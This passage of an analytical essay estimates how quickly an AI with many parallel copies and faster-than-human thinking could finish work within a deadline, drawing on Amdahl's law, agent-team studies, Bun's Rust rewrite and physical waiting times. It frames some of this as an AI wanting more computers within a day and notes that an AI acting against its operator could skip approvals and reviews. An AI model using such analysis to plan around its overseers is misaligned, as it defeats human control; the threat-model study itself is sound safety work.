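| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8, 9, 16 and 17 hours | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours | $617 |

Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 other problems, two to five at each, and solved none of them. Including those, 14 of its 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the 14 successes would have been spread over about a dozen problems. Instead, they were spread over five, and two of those problems accounted for ten of the successes.

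Some of the 56 may still be within Astra's reach. If Astra has a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. By 29 October 2026, the list of solutions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had grown to 17 problems, many of them solved in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Astra had failed to solve 12 of the 17 in these tests, so its failure on a problem did not show that nobody could solve it that autumn.

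When several copies solve the same problem, their arguments sometimes differ. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74, and three among the four proofs of problem 126. The two disproofs of problem 1 were essentially the same.

More copies under the original $300 limit might not have found the three extra solutions, because every recorded success on problems 1, 548 and 571 cost more than that. One of these successes, on problem 1, came from the benchmark run itself. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the test charged it at about half its eventual rate, and the attempt succeeded after $405 of work. Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the official score for that reason. Runs usually reached the money limit well before the time limit, since long runs cost around $15 an hour and used up $300 in about 20 hours.

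The working times also show that an attempt needs some minimum time to succeed. The six disproofs of problem 74 took 10.8 hours on average, and the quickest took 5, so starting all six together would have produced an answer about twice as fast as a typical single run. If success had been equally likely in every hour, six copies would have cut the wait sixfold, to 1.8 hours. The attempts differed in setup and six is a small sample, but problem 126 follows the same pattern. Four copies would have cut the wait there from an average of 12.5 hours to 8.

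Ignoring any waiting not counted in working time, these runs would still have solved problems 74, 126 and 548 within a 24-hour deadline. The successful runs on problems 1 and 571 took from 27 to 84 hours, so they would have missed the deadline no matter how many other copies ran alongside them.

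## Many copies dividing one task

An operator can also split a task into parts and give each copy a different one. This can finish the task sooner than any single copy could, whereas having each copy attempt the whole task takes at least as long as the quickest attempt. But a thousand copies rarely finish a thousand times sooner, because some steps have to wait for others and the copies must fit their parts together.

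### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one copy 100 hours. Ten of those hours are work that must be done in sequence, such as choosing a design at the start and assembling the parts at the end, and the other 90 can be split evenly among any number of copies. A thousand copies finish the 90 hours of work in 5.4 minutes, but the sequential work still takes ten hours. The project therefore takes 10.09 hours, which is about 9.9 times as fast as one copy.

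The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction *f* of the work is sequential, *k* copies finish sooner than one copy by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *k*)

This is Amdahl's law, and it keeps the speed-up below 1/*f* however many copies take part.

| Sequential share | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
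| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |

The law gives the time that the copies need to finish a fixed task, but under a deadline the time is fixed and the copies may have a choice of tasks. If sequential work takes ten hours of a 24-hour limit, a thousand copies can do 14,000 hours of divisible work in the remaining 14 hours. A search for flaws in a large body of software could use all 14,000 hours, since each copy can read different files. An AI with many copies and little time therefore gains most from projects with little sequential work and a lot of work that can be done in parallel.

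### Work and depth

Amdahl's law treats a project as one sequential block and one divisible block, but most projects mix the two. A more general estimate uses two quantities. The total work *W* is the time one copy would need to do everything, and the serial depth *D* is the time it would need for the longest chain of dependent steps. If handing work over costs nothing, the time that *k* copies need is at most about

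*W*/*k* + *D*

This follows from breaking the project into one-hour steps and sorting them into *D* layers, so that each step depends only on steps in earlier layers. With 100 copies, a layer of 250 steps takes three hours rather than two and a half, because copies can't split a step. This rounding adds less than an hour per layer, or at most *D* hours in total, and the unrounded times add up to *W*/*k*. No schedule can be shorter than either *W*/*k* or *D* hours, so the estimate is at most twice the shortest possible time.

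If each copy also works *s* times faster than a person, the estimate shrinks to (*W*/*k* + *D*)/*s*. The table applies this to a project with 10,000 hours of work and a serial depth of 100 hours, both measured at human speed.

| Serial speed-up | Copies | Time needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 hours |
| 1 | 1,000 | 110 hours |
| 1 | 10,000 | 101 hours |
| 10 | 100 | 20 hours |
| 10 | 1,000 | 11 hours |

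A hundred copies can meet a 24-hour deadline at ten times human speed, but no number of copies can meet it at human speed, because the longest chain alone takes 100 hours. Extra copies are usually cheaper than extra speed on present hardware, so an operator would normally add copies until *W*/*k* is small compared with *D*, and only then pay for more speed.

A better method can sometimes shorten the chain of steps that must be done in order. Adding up 1,000 numbers with a running total takes 999 additions in sequence. If the copies add the numbers in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on, they need only ten rounds.

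Other tasks are hard to rearrange this way. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) gives the example of a program in which each instruction can change a stored number or skip ahead, depending on the numbers stored at that point. A copy that starts in the middle lacks those numbers and can't determine which instructions to follow.

### One fast mind or ten ordinary ones

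*Superintelligence 5*, the reading-group post on Bostrom's book, compares speed with numbers using the example of searching the internet for a fact. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people at normal speed would find it only a little sooner than one would, depending on how much their individual times vary and how cleverly they complement each other. The post suggests that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well.

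A single copy running at ten times human speed can do the work of ten ordinary workers. It can spend six minutes of every hour on each of ten jobs, so each job advances as quickly as it would with its own worker. But ten ordinary workers can't finish a single job as quickly as the fast copy if each step has to wait for the previous one.

The post also raises the counterpoint that people in a group often have different knowledge and approaches, so together they may do much more productive thinking than one of them could. It answers that a single fast system could try varied approaches at different times.

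For language models, that answer is only partly right. One fast model can follow ten sets of instructions in turn, but it has the same gaps in its knowledge each time, just as copies of it would. Ten different models could beat a single model running ten times as fast if the solution depends on knowledge that only one of the ten has.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how much adding scientists helps science. One claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly as fast as the number of scientists rose, and argued that researchers can't absorb most of what others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The figures are weak evidence because they came from an unpublished analysis. Still, a thousand copies that each had to read the others' results would also have trouble keeping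 up.

### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

Some problems may require a long chain of dependent steps, whatever method a solver uses. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that many important problems in machine learning are of this kind, and that progress on them requires more sequential computing as well as more parallel computing. In their Sudoku example, a solver can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on the others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computing as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy ones.

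Their definition comes from complexity theory, which studies how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the size of its input. A problem counts as parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it without growing too wide or too deep. The width can grow no faster than a power of the input size, and the depth, or number of layers, no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input size. For an input of a million items, the square of the base-2 logarithm is about 400, so a parallel method might need a few hundred layers where a step-by-step method needs a million steps. Liu and colleagues call every other problem inherently serial.

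The hypothesis names four kinds of problem as inherently serial:

- Cellular automata, which are grids of cells that repeatedly update according to their neighbours' states. One of them, Rule 110, has only eight rules but can carry out any computation. In general, the only way to find a later row is to work through the earlier ones.
- Many-body mechanics, such as predicting where a set of colliding particles will be at a later time. In principle, billiard balls bouncing off one another can also carry out any computation.
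- Sequential decision problems, in which one choice affects the situation for the next.
- Mathematical question answering.

This classification assumes that some problems have no fast parallel method even though an ordinary computer can solve them in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a power of the input size. Most researchers believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

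Copies can avoid some waiting by guessing ahead. If the next stage depends on a yes-or-no result, one copy can prepare for "yes" and another for "no". But covering every combination of ten such results takes 1,024 copies, and covering thirty takes more than a billion. Liu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in neural networks, where making a network shallower can require exponentially greater width. A single pass through a standard language model has a fixed number of layers, so the model gets more sequential computation by writing out a chain of thought.

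Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their argument concerns the general, worst case. A parallel method may handle most practical instances, and an approximate answer may be good enough. They also suggest replacing a hard problem with a coarser one. For example, ordinary computers can efficiently check whether a large number is prime, but nobody knows an efficient way for them to find its factors if it isn't prime.

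These exceptions matter for deadlines because an AI that wants more computers needs a plan that will probably work, not an exact forecast of what everyone will do. The theory also describes how depth grows with the size of a problem, so it is little help in estimating how many hours a task will take. An ordinary program can compute thousands of rows of Rule 110 in a moment. A long chain of steps threatens a deadline mainly when each step needs the AI's own reasoning or a slow event outside the AI.

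Keiblinger argues that long agent tasks often have such chains. An agent working on a computer usually sees only part of the computer's state, such as one screen of a file or a list of recent changes, and must update its picture after every action. In his tests on artificial tasks, models that process a whole sequence in parallel failed abruptly as the chains got longer. A small recurrent network, which has to process its input in order, handled considerably longer chains. He tested only what models can compute internally, and he acknowledges that a written chain of thought can store some of the missing information.

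### Teams of agents in controlled tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The study used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave teams and single agents the same tools and total computing budget.

The four types of team differed in who could communicate with whom. In independent teams, agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without checking them. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and combines the results. In decentralised teams, agents debated as equals. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let the other agents exchange messages.

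| Task set | One agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 57% | −39% | −70% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. One agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to take these subjects in turn and often didn't search widely enough.

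The crafting game, based on Minecraft, involved little work that could be divided. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Independent agents did worst, with a success rate of 17%.

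Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents tended to reduce success on tasks that one agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. Their evidence for this threshold is weaker than their evidence for the contrast between tasks, because the corresponding term in their statistical model was only suggestive after they corrected for testing many terms at once.

The study measured success on a fixed budget and doesn't report how much time the teams saved. With a fixed budget, each member of a team can do less reasoning than an agent working alone. Under a wall-clock deadline, an operator with enough hardware can give every copy a full budget, so the teams' losses in the crafting game might be smaller. Three agents would still not shorten a chain of three steps.

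### Kimi's agent swarm

The Chinese company Moonshot AI says its Kimi K2.5 model can direct a "swarm" of up to 100 sub-agents and finish some tasks up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. This comparison is from wide searches, where the swarm needed between a third and less than a quarter as many sequential steps as a single agent to reach a given score. In its internal evaluations, the company also reports an 80% cut in running time, which is a fivefold speed-up.

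Wide searches are easy to divide. In one of Kimi's examples, a user wants the top three creators in each of 100 niche subjects on YouTube, and the model creates 100 sub-agents to search in parallel.

Kimi trained the orchestrator using a measure called critical steps. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes two steps and ten sub-agents take five each, the stage counts as seven steps, although the agents took 52 in total. If one of the sub-agents needs 30 steps, the stage counts as 32. Starting more sub-agents lowers the count only if it shortens the longest chain of steps.

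Early in training, the orchestrator tended to do everything with one agent, a failure Kimi calls serial collapse. Kimi therefore rewarded the orchestrator for starting sub-agents. To keep it from starting many of them for no purpose, Kimi also rewarded it for subtasks the sub-agents completed. Kimi gradually reduced both rewards to zero during training, leaving only the reward for doing the task well.

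Even on tasks that suit it, the swarm's speed-up is far below the number of sub-agents. If a run with 100 sub-agents was 4.5 times faster, that would match Amdahl's law for a task that was 21% sequential. Uneven subtasks and the orchestrator's own work could also limit the speed-up.

Outside evidence is limited. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) says that Kimi has not published enough about its data and training for others to reproduce the method. *SwarmBench* (2026) independently tested models as orchestrators. K2.5 ran more of its work in parallel than any other model, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly less parallel work. The paper concludes that the saving depended on how well the orchestrator arranged the work, including whether it avoided repetition and needless waiting, rather than on how many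 sub-agents ran at once.

In *AgentR*, Samanta, Saha and colleagues (2026) estimate a similar speed-up for a much simpler system, where scoring research papers in parallel would be up to 4.3 times faster than scoring them one by one. They calculated this from the recorded lengths of individual model calls and didn't time the two methods against each other.

### Sixteen agents write a compiler

Early in 2026, sixteen copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into machine instructions. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the project and describes it in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The copies produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

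Carlini used no orchestrator. Each agent chose a task and claimed it by adding a small text file to a shared folder, which made other agents choose a different task. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and uploaded the result.

This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to compiling a different small open-source project.

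The agents stopped making progress when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel was in effect one huge test, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. As a result, the sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

Carlini divided the work again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. His new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the agents' compiler had compiled its share correctly. If it failed, an agent could switch more files back to GCC until it found the ones causing the failure. Each agent could now work on different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler handled two particular files together, so the agents then had to search for such pairs.

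The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. But Carlini reports that it still relies on GCC for one stage of booting Linux on standard PC processors, and that the code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's unoptimised output. According to Willison (2026), Chris Lattner, who created the Swift language and the LLVM compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. Carlini did not time a single agent on the same project, so his account doesn't show how much the team sped up the work.

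The kernel stage shows that a project's depth can depend on the test its workers use. The kernel always had thousands of files, but with a single pass-or-fail result the agents could find only one bug at a time. Using GCC as a reference let them look for many at once. They had this reference because they were rebuilding something that already existed, and a team attempting something new may not have one.

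### Bun's move to Rust in eleven days

In May 2026, a larger team of copies translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

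The job could be split into 1,448 pieces because each Zig file could become one Rust file. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude so that separate agents would make consistent choices. Another set of agents recorded how each part of the program should manage its memory. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448.

Within about two minutes, the agents were interfering with one another. One set aside all uncommitted changes in the shared code, another brought stored changes back, and a third discarded everything not yet saved to the project's history. Sumner banned the commands that did this. Bun's code took up too much disk space for every agent to have its own copy, so he split the agents into four groups of sixteen, each sharing one copy.

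At their peak, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. Two other agents reviewed every line. They were told to look for mistakes and saw only the changes, not the author's reasoning. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the work and changing the agents' instructions when something went wrong.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation took about two days and that fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent on preparation, getting the program to pass its tests, and tidying the code. If the agents had translated every file instantly, they would have shortened the project by less than a fifth.

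The 11 days are Sumner's own figure, and the year he compares them with is an estimate. The claim that the new version works well enough for real use has some outside support. In July, Willison (2026) inspected his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found evidence that it was running the Rust version of Bun. The project had an unusually complete specification, because the old program showed what every part of the new one should do, and its tests made about a million checks.

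### What coordination costs

Exchanging messages takes time. Suppose an orchestrator working at human speed spends 36 seconds on each copy, writing its instructions and reading its report. In the 10,000-hour project with a serial depth of 100 hours, the time needed becomes at most about

10,000/*k* + 100 + 0.01*k* hours

A hundred copies need 201 hours and a thousand need 120, but ten thousand need 201 again, because the orchestrator spends 100 hours on messages. Adding team leaders would reduce this time. If each leader handles ten others, a thousand copies need three levels, and passing everything up and down takes 18 minutes instead of ten hours. However, some detail gets lost because every leader has to summarise. Faster copies also read and write messages faster, so a higher speed-up shortens the time spent on messages too.

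In Kim and colleagues' tests, a single agent took an average of 7.2 turns per task, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Independent teams took 11.4 turns in total, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The researchers fitted a curve in which total turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. If that holds, doubling the size of a team more than triples the total turns, so each member takes about 65% more. The curve is only a rough guide because teams of the same size differed widely and most were small. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven, while centralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five agents.

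*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for teams of agents building software. Token use per agent fell as teams grew to about eight members, then rose. Token use doesn't measure elapsed time, however, so a larger team could use more tokens and still finish sooner.

Copies also repeat one another's work. Kim and colleagues report redundancy of 0.41 for centralised teams and 0.50 for decentralised ones. They define redundancy in one place as the share of subtasks that more than one agent performed, and in another as the similarity of the agents' outputs, so some caution is needed with these numbers. If a team of sixteen did half its subtasks twice, it would complete about as much work as eleven agents that never overlapped. Carlini found that his agents often rewrote functions that already existed in the compiler, and he assigned one agent to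 merge the duplicates.

Merging can create a queue, because each change to a shared program has to fit with those already made. At the busiest point of Sumner's project, the agents saved 695 sets of changes in an hour. If each set had needed a one-minute check of the whole program before the next could be added, the agents could have saved at most 60 an hour. Sumner had told them not to compile the program or run any other slow command while translating, so they didn't have to wait for one another. But nobody knew whether the parts fitted together until the translation was finished, and at that point none of the new code worked.

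## Waiting for tools, people and physical processes

Some delays last just as long however fast an AI thinks and however many copies it has. A set of software tests takes as long to run for a fast model as for a slow one, and a supplier who reads email twice a day won't answer sooner because the sender thinks quickly. If thinking and waiting alternate, the hours a plan takes from start to finish are

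*C*/*s* + *L*

The critical path is the chain of thinking and waiting that determines how soon the plan can finish. *C* is the thinking on that path, in hours at human speed, and *L* is the external latency on it, in hours of real time. The serial speed-up *s* divides only *C*.

Suppose a plan needs 400 hours of thinking and 20 hours of waiting, and the deadline is 24 hours away. At human speed the plan takes 420 hours. At 100 times human speed the thinking takes four hours, so the plan finishes exactly on time. If the waiting took 30 hours instead, the plan would miss the deadline however fast the thinking was.

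| Serial speed-up | Total time, *L* = 20 | Total time, *L* = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 420 hours | 430 hours |
| 10 | 60 hours | 70 hours |
| 100 | 24 hours | 34 hours |
| 1,000 | 20.4 hours | 30.4 hours |
| No limit | 20 hours | 30 hours |

The part that doesn't speed up limits the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. Because this plan includes 20 hours of waiting, it can never run more than 21 times as fast as it does at human speed.

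To finish within *T* hours, an AI needs a speed-up of at least *C*/(*T* − *L*). For the same 400 hours of thinking and a 24-hour deadline, the required speed-up is about 29 times if the waiting takes 10 hours, 100 times if it takes 20, and 400 times if it takes 23. Cutting the waiting from 20 hours to 10 therefore helps about as much as making the AI three and a half times faster.

Speed can also change which chain is critical. For example, an AI might have to write control software that needs 300 hours of thinking and two hours of tests, while a courier takes 22 hours to bring the machine that will run it. At human speed the software takes 302 hours, so the delivery doesn't affect when the project finishes. At 100 times human speed the software is ready after five hours, and the project finishes when the machine arrives 17 hours later.

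### Tool calls

An AI agent usually works in a loop. The model decides on an action, such as running a command or searching the web, then waits for the result and thinks again. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) timed this loop in about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own work.

The agents took 4.3 minutes on average to complete a request. Across all requests, tools accounted for 59.8% of the time and text generation for 41.0%. The total exceeds 100%, presumably because the two sometimes overlap. Half of the tool calls lasted 0.3 seconds or less, while the 4% that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time.

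Some of this tool time would shrink with a faster model. Zhu and colleagues count a call that starts another AI agent as a tool call, although the second agent spends much of its time thinking. They also count calls used to ask the user a question. For Codex, about 19% of the measured tool time was not spent running the tool itself, and they suspect that some of the longest gaps came from waiting for approval to run a command.

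On standard benchmarks, tools mostly take a smaller share of the time. In *SPORK* (2026), they took 16% on a set of business-database tasks with simulated delays, and 37% on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The median BrowseComp tool call took 1.19 seconds, but one in twenty took 70 seconds or more. *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports 40% for command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 74% for a single task called Parameter golf.

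These shares depend on how fast the model is. If tools take 40% of a run's time and the model becomes ten times faster, the run takes 46% as long as before, and tools account for 87% of the new total. The table gives each workload's potential gain from faster thinking alone.

| Workload | Tools' share of time now | Gain if the model is 10 times faster | Gain if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
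| Business databases (*SPORK*) | 16% | 4.1 times | 6.3 times |
| Web research (*SPORK*) | 37% | 2.3 times | 2.7 times |
| Command-line tasks (*TomasuLLM*) | 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| Developers' own requests (Zhu and colleagues) | 60% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Parameter golf (*TomasuLLM*) | 74% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |

Other studies disagree about whether the model or the rest of the system takes longer. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model took most of the time in every workload it examined. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that other components dominated in five of ten applications. *AgentCgroup* (2026) also counted the time to start the agent and its isolated workspace, which was 31% to 48% of the total for tasks lasting five to eleven minutes. Because that startup time is fixed, it would be a smaller share of a longer task.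 But even with the lowest tool share in the table, a model of unlimited speed would finish at most about six times sooner.

### Timely Machine: more steps or better ones

The delay after each action also affects how an agent should spend its time. *Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total time of a run as generation time plus tool time, summed over its steps. When tools are much slower than the model, the number of steps that fit is roughly the time allowed divided by the delay of one tool call, so a faster model gets hardly any more steps.

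Suppose a small model thinks for two seconds before each action and a large one for ten. With instant tools, the small model can take 300 steps in ten minutes and the large one 60. If every tool call takes 50 seconds, the small model completes 11 steps and the large one 10, so the large model gets more done if its choices are even slightly better.

Ma and colleagues tested this with four text adventure games, in which a player types commands and reads what happens. The games respond instantly, so the researchers could add delays of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds per action. They ran six sizes of the Qwen3 model, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on the same hardware. In the game *Detective*, with no delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8-billion-parameter model beat both larger ones. With the 50-second delay, the 32-billion-parameter model scored highest in all four games. Models with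 4 billion parameters or fewer did worse than the larger ones at every delay, because their extra steps didn't make up for poor choices.

Making a model 100 times faster has the same effect on the balance between thinking and waiting as making every tool 100 times slower. At that speed, an AI that waits 50 seconds for a result has 83 minutes of subjective time to plan its next move. A very fast AI with slow tools should therefore plan each action at length, and under a deadline it may lose to a slower AI with better judgment.

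Extra time clearly raised the models' scores in the games but made little difference on four machine-learning tasks, where most of the time goes on running the code. On those tasks, the first few programs an agent wrote often determined its score. Larger models sometimes used methods so complicated that their code ran past the time limit. These were small tasks, so they are weak evidence about projects that last for days.

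The researchers also trained a model to use a clock. They gave it a tool that reports elapsed time and rewarded it only when it finished within a time limit, with a bonus for correct answers that used more of the allowed time. For testing, they set the limit at three-quarters of the time a problem had taken with no limit. On competition mathematics, the original 8-billion-parameter model finished 30% of the problems in time, and the trained version finished 53%. Accuracy rose less, from 27% to 33%, because a model can finish a hard problem on time and still get it wrong.

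### People: METR's two-hour exercise

People usually take longer to respond than software does. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the median gap before a developer's next message was 1.4 minutes, but one gap in ten lasted longer than 20.6 minutes and one in a hundred longer than 13.9 hours. The gaps made up 92% of total session time, or 64% if each counts for at most an hour. Many of them were probably lunches and nights rather than time spent on a reply, but an agent that can't continue without an answer has to wait either way.

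*We spent 2 hours working in the future* (Kwa, 2026) describes METR's exercise with imaginary agents that had a 200-hour time horizon. Three researchers played themselves for two simulated days, and Kwa decided the results. Their agents ran twice as fast as Claude Opus 4.6's fast mode. Everyone outside METR still had the technology of February 2026.

Most participants guessed that they had done three to five times as much work as they would have with real agents, whose time horizon was about one-seventeenth as long. Kwa warns that optimism may have inflated these guesses. The agents carried out ideas almost as soon as the researchers thought of them, so the researchers spent their time choosing what to do next, checking work and trying to understand the results. Overnight, the agents could do perhaps 200 human hours of work, but only on suitable tasks, such as improving a well-defined score.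 The researchers had to plan their projects so that such a task was ready each evening.

Kwa then sketched a future METR project, a study of whether several AIs could work together to sabotage research. He imagined it taking about 42 days with only about eight hours of agent work, not counting the test runs. Several of the longer steps ran in parallel:

- Two days for METR's leadership to give provisional approval.
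- Six days for human contractors to check a sample of the tasks.
- Ten days for an AI company to provide access to an unreleased model.
- Ten days to fine-tune some public models.
- Five days of internal review, and another three later on.
- Fourteen days for the company to review the findings before publication.

If the agents had worked ten times faster, the project would have finished at most about seven hours sooner. Kwa expects people to adapt by running several projects at once, and he expects competition to push some organisations to shorten reviews and speed up experiments.

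The schedule is a guess about one careful organisation, and it includes delays from both human checks and model training. The approvals and reviews exist because people want to check the work, so an AI acting against its operator's wishes could skip them, but it would still have to wait for the models to train.

### Amodei's limits on the returns to intelligence

The longest waits are outside software. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, considers them in an essay about what AI could do for medicine and the economy. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines millions of copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would hold them back, and lists five factors:

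- The speed of the outside world: cells, animals, machines and people take their own time, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- The need for data: particle physicists already have more theories than their data can decide between.
- Intrinsic complexity: nobody can predict a chaotic system far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially.
- Constraints from humans: laws, habits and governments change slowly.
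- Physical laws: light has a maximum speed, and computing needs a minimum amount of energy.

Human constraints and the speed of the outside world mostly add to *L*. Missing data adds to *L* only if someone can collect it, and *L* then includes the time to build the instrument for collecting it. Intrinsic complexity doesn't fit the formula, because no amount of thinking or waiting gives a reliable long-range forecast of a chaotic system.

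Most of Amodei's examples come from biology. Cell growth and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and experiments on people often take years. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, far faster than usual. Amodei thinks two months would have been possible, which is still about 60 times as long as a one-day deadline.

Other physical and political projects have similar minimum times. An international delivery usually takes days. Builders commonly judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, and a large building needs many such steps, one after another. American federal agencies often give the public 30 to 60 days to comment on a proposed rule. Using an AI to draft the rule in a minute doesn't shorten the comment period.

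The next table compares the waits that these sources describe. For the shorter waits, the last column shows how many an agent could complete one after another in 24 hours if it did nothing else. Kwa's two figures come from his imagined project.

| Wait | Length | Source | Number in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical web tool call | 1.19 seconds | *SPORK* | About 73,000 |
| Slow web tool call | 70 seconds | *SPORK* | 1,234 |
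| Typical gap before a user's message | 1.4 minutes | Zhu and colleagues | About 1,000 |
| Long gap before a user's message | 20.6 minutes | Zhu and colleagues | 69 |
| Provisional approval of a project | 2 days | Kwa | None |
| Fine-tuning several models | 10 days | Kwa | None |
| Growing cells | Days or weeks | Amodei | Usually none |
| Animal experiments | Months | Amodei | None |
| Experiments on people | Years | Amodei | None |

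According to *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group on Bostrom's book, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that faster thought can't speed up progress very much because slower processes will soon hold it back.

Amodei thinks that goes too far. His best evidence is that people have often been slow to use what they already had. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Better thinking could have saved much of that time. He guesses that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, but he is very sceptical that it could compress 100 years into one, because some experiments have to follow others and too many would have to work the first time.

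Amodei also distinguishes the short run from the long run. Given a few years, an AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces animal experiments, or help to reform clinical trials. An AI with a one-day deadline has to rely on existing methods and institutions, unless it can build and use a new method within the day. Amodei's optimism about the coming decade is therefore compatible with a one-day deadline ruling out nearly all laboratory work.

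### Shortening the wait

An AI can often choose a plan that involves less waiting. Suppose the 30 hours of waiting that made the earlier plan impossible consist of two eight-hour experiments in sequence, an eight-hour delivery and six hours for an expert's reply. At 100 times human speed, the whole plan takes 34 hours, so the AI has to cut at least ten hours of waiting to meet the deadline.

The AI could start the second experiment before the first one ends. If the first has four plausible results, the AI can set up four versions of the second and run all five experiments at once, which saves eight hours. Kwa expects researchers to do this with long experiments that they aren't yet sure they need. The number of versions multiplies with each further stage, as it does when copies guess ahead, and here each version also needs its own equipment. The method can't shorten any single experiment,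 and if the AI didn't foresee the first result, it has to run the second experiment afterwards and doesn't save the eight hours.

*TomasuLLM* applies the same idea to tool calls. An extra model guesses the agent's next actions so that tools can start early. On Parameter golf, this made the agent a little more than twice as fast. The whole run took less time than the tool calls alone had taken before, which suggests that some calls ran in parallel, although tool times on this task also varied from run to run. Guessing matters because agents can rarely plan parallel calls in advance. *SPORK* found that only 15% to 25% of calls in two benchmarks could run in parallel with the previous call.

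Thinking during a wait saves less. If an AI could do all its thinking while waiting, the total time would fall from *C*/*s* + *L* to the larger of the two terms. With four hours of thinking and 30 of waiting, it would fall from 34 hours to 30.

Asking many people at once can shorten the wait for a reply. If each of twenty experts has a 15% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 96%. Together with the overlapping experiments, that would cut the waiting from 30 hours to 17, and the plan would finish in 21 hours. This works only if any of the experts can provide what the AI needs, so it doesn't help when the AI needs a particular person's signature. Each person also still needs time to read the question, and sending more messages makes it more likely that someone will wonder who is asking and why.

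Money mostly removes time spent in queues or on work that can be shared, for example by buying a courier who leaves at once or more chips for a training run. The courier still has to travel the distance, and paying more doesn't make cells divide faster. An AI can also shorten some digital waits by improving the tool it is waiting for, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with the fine-tuning program in RE-Bench.

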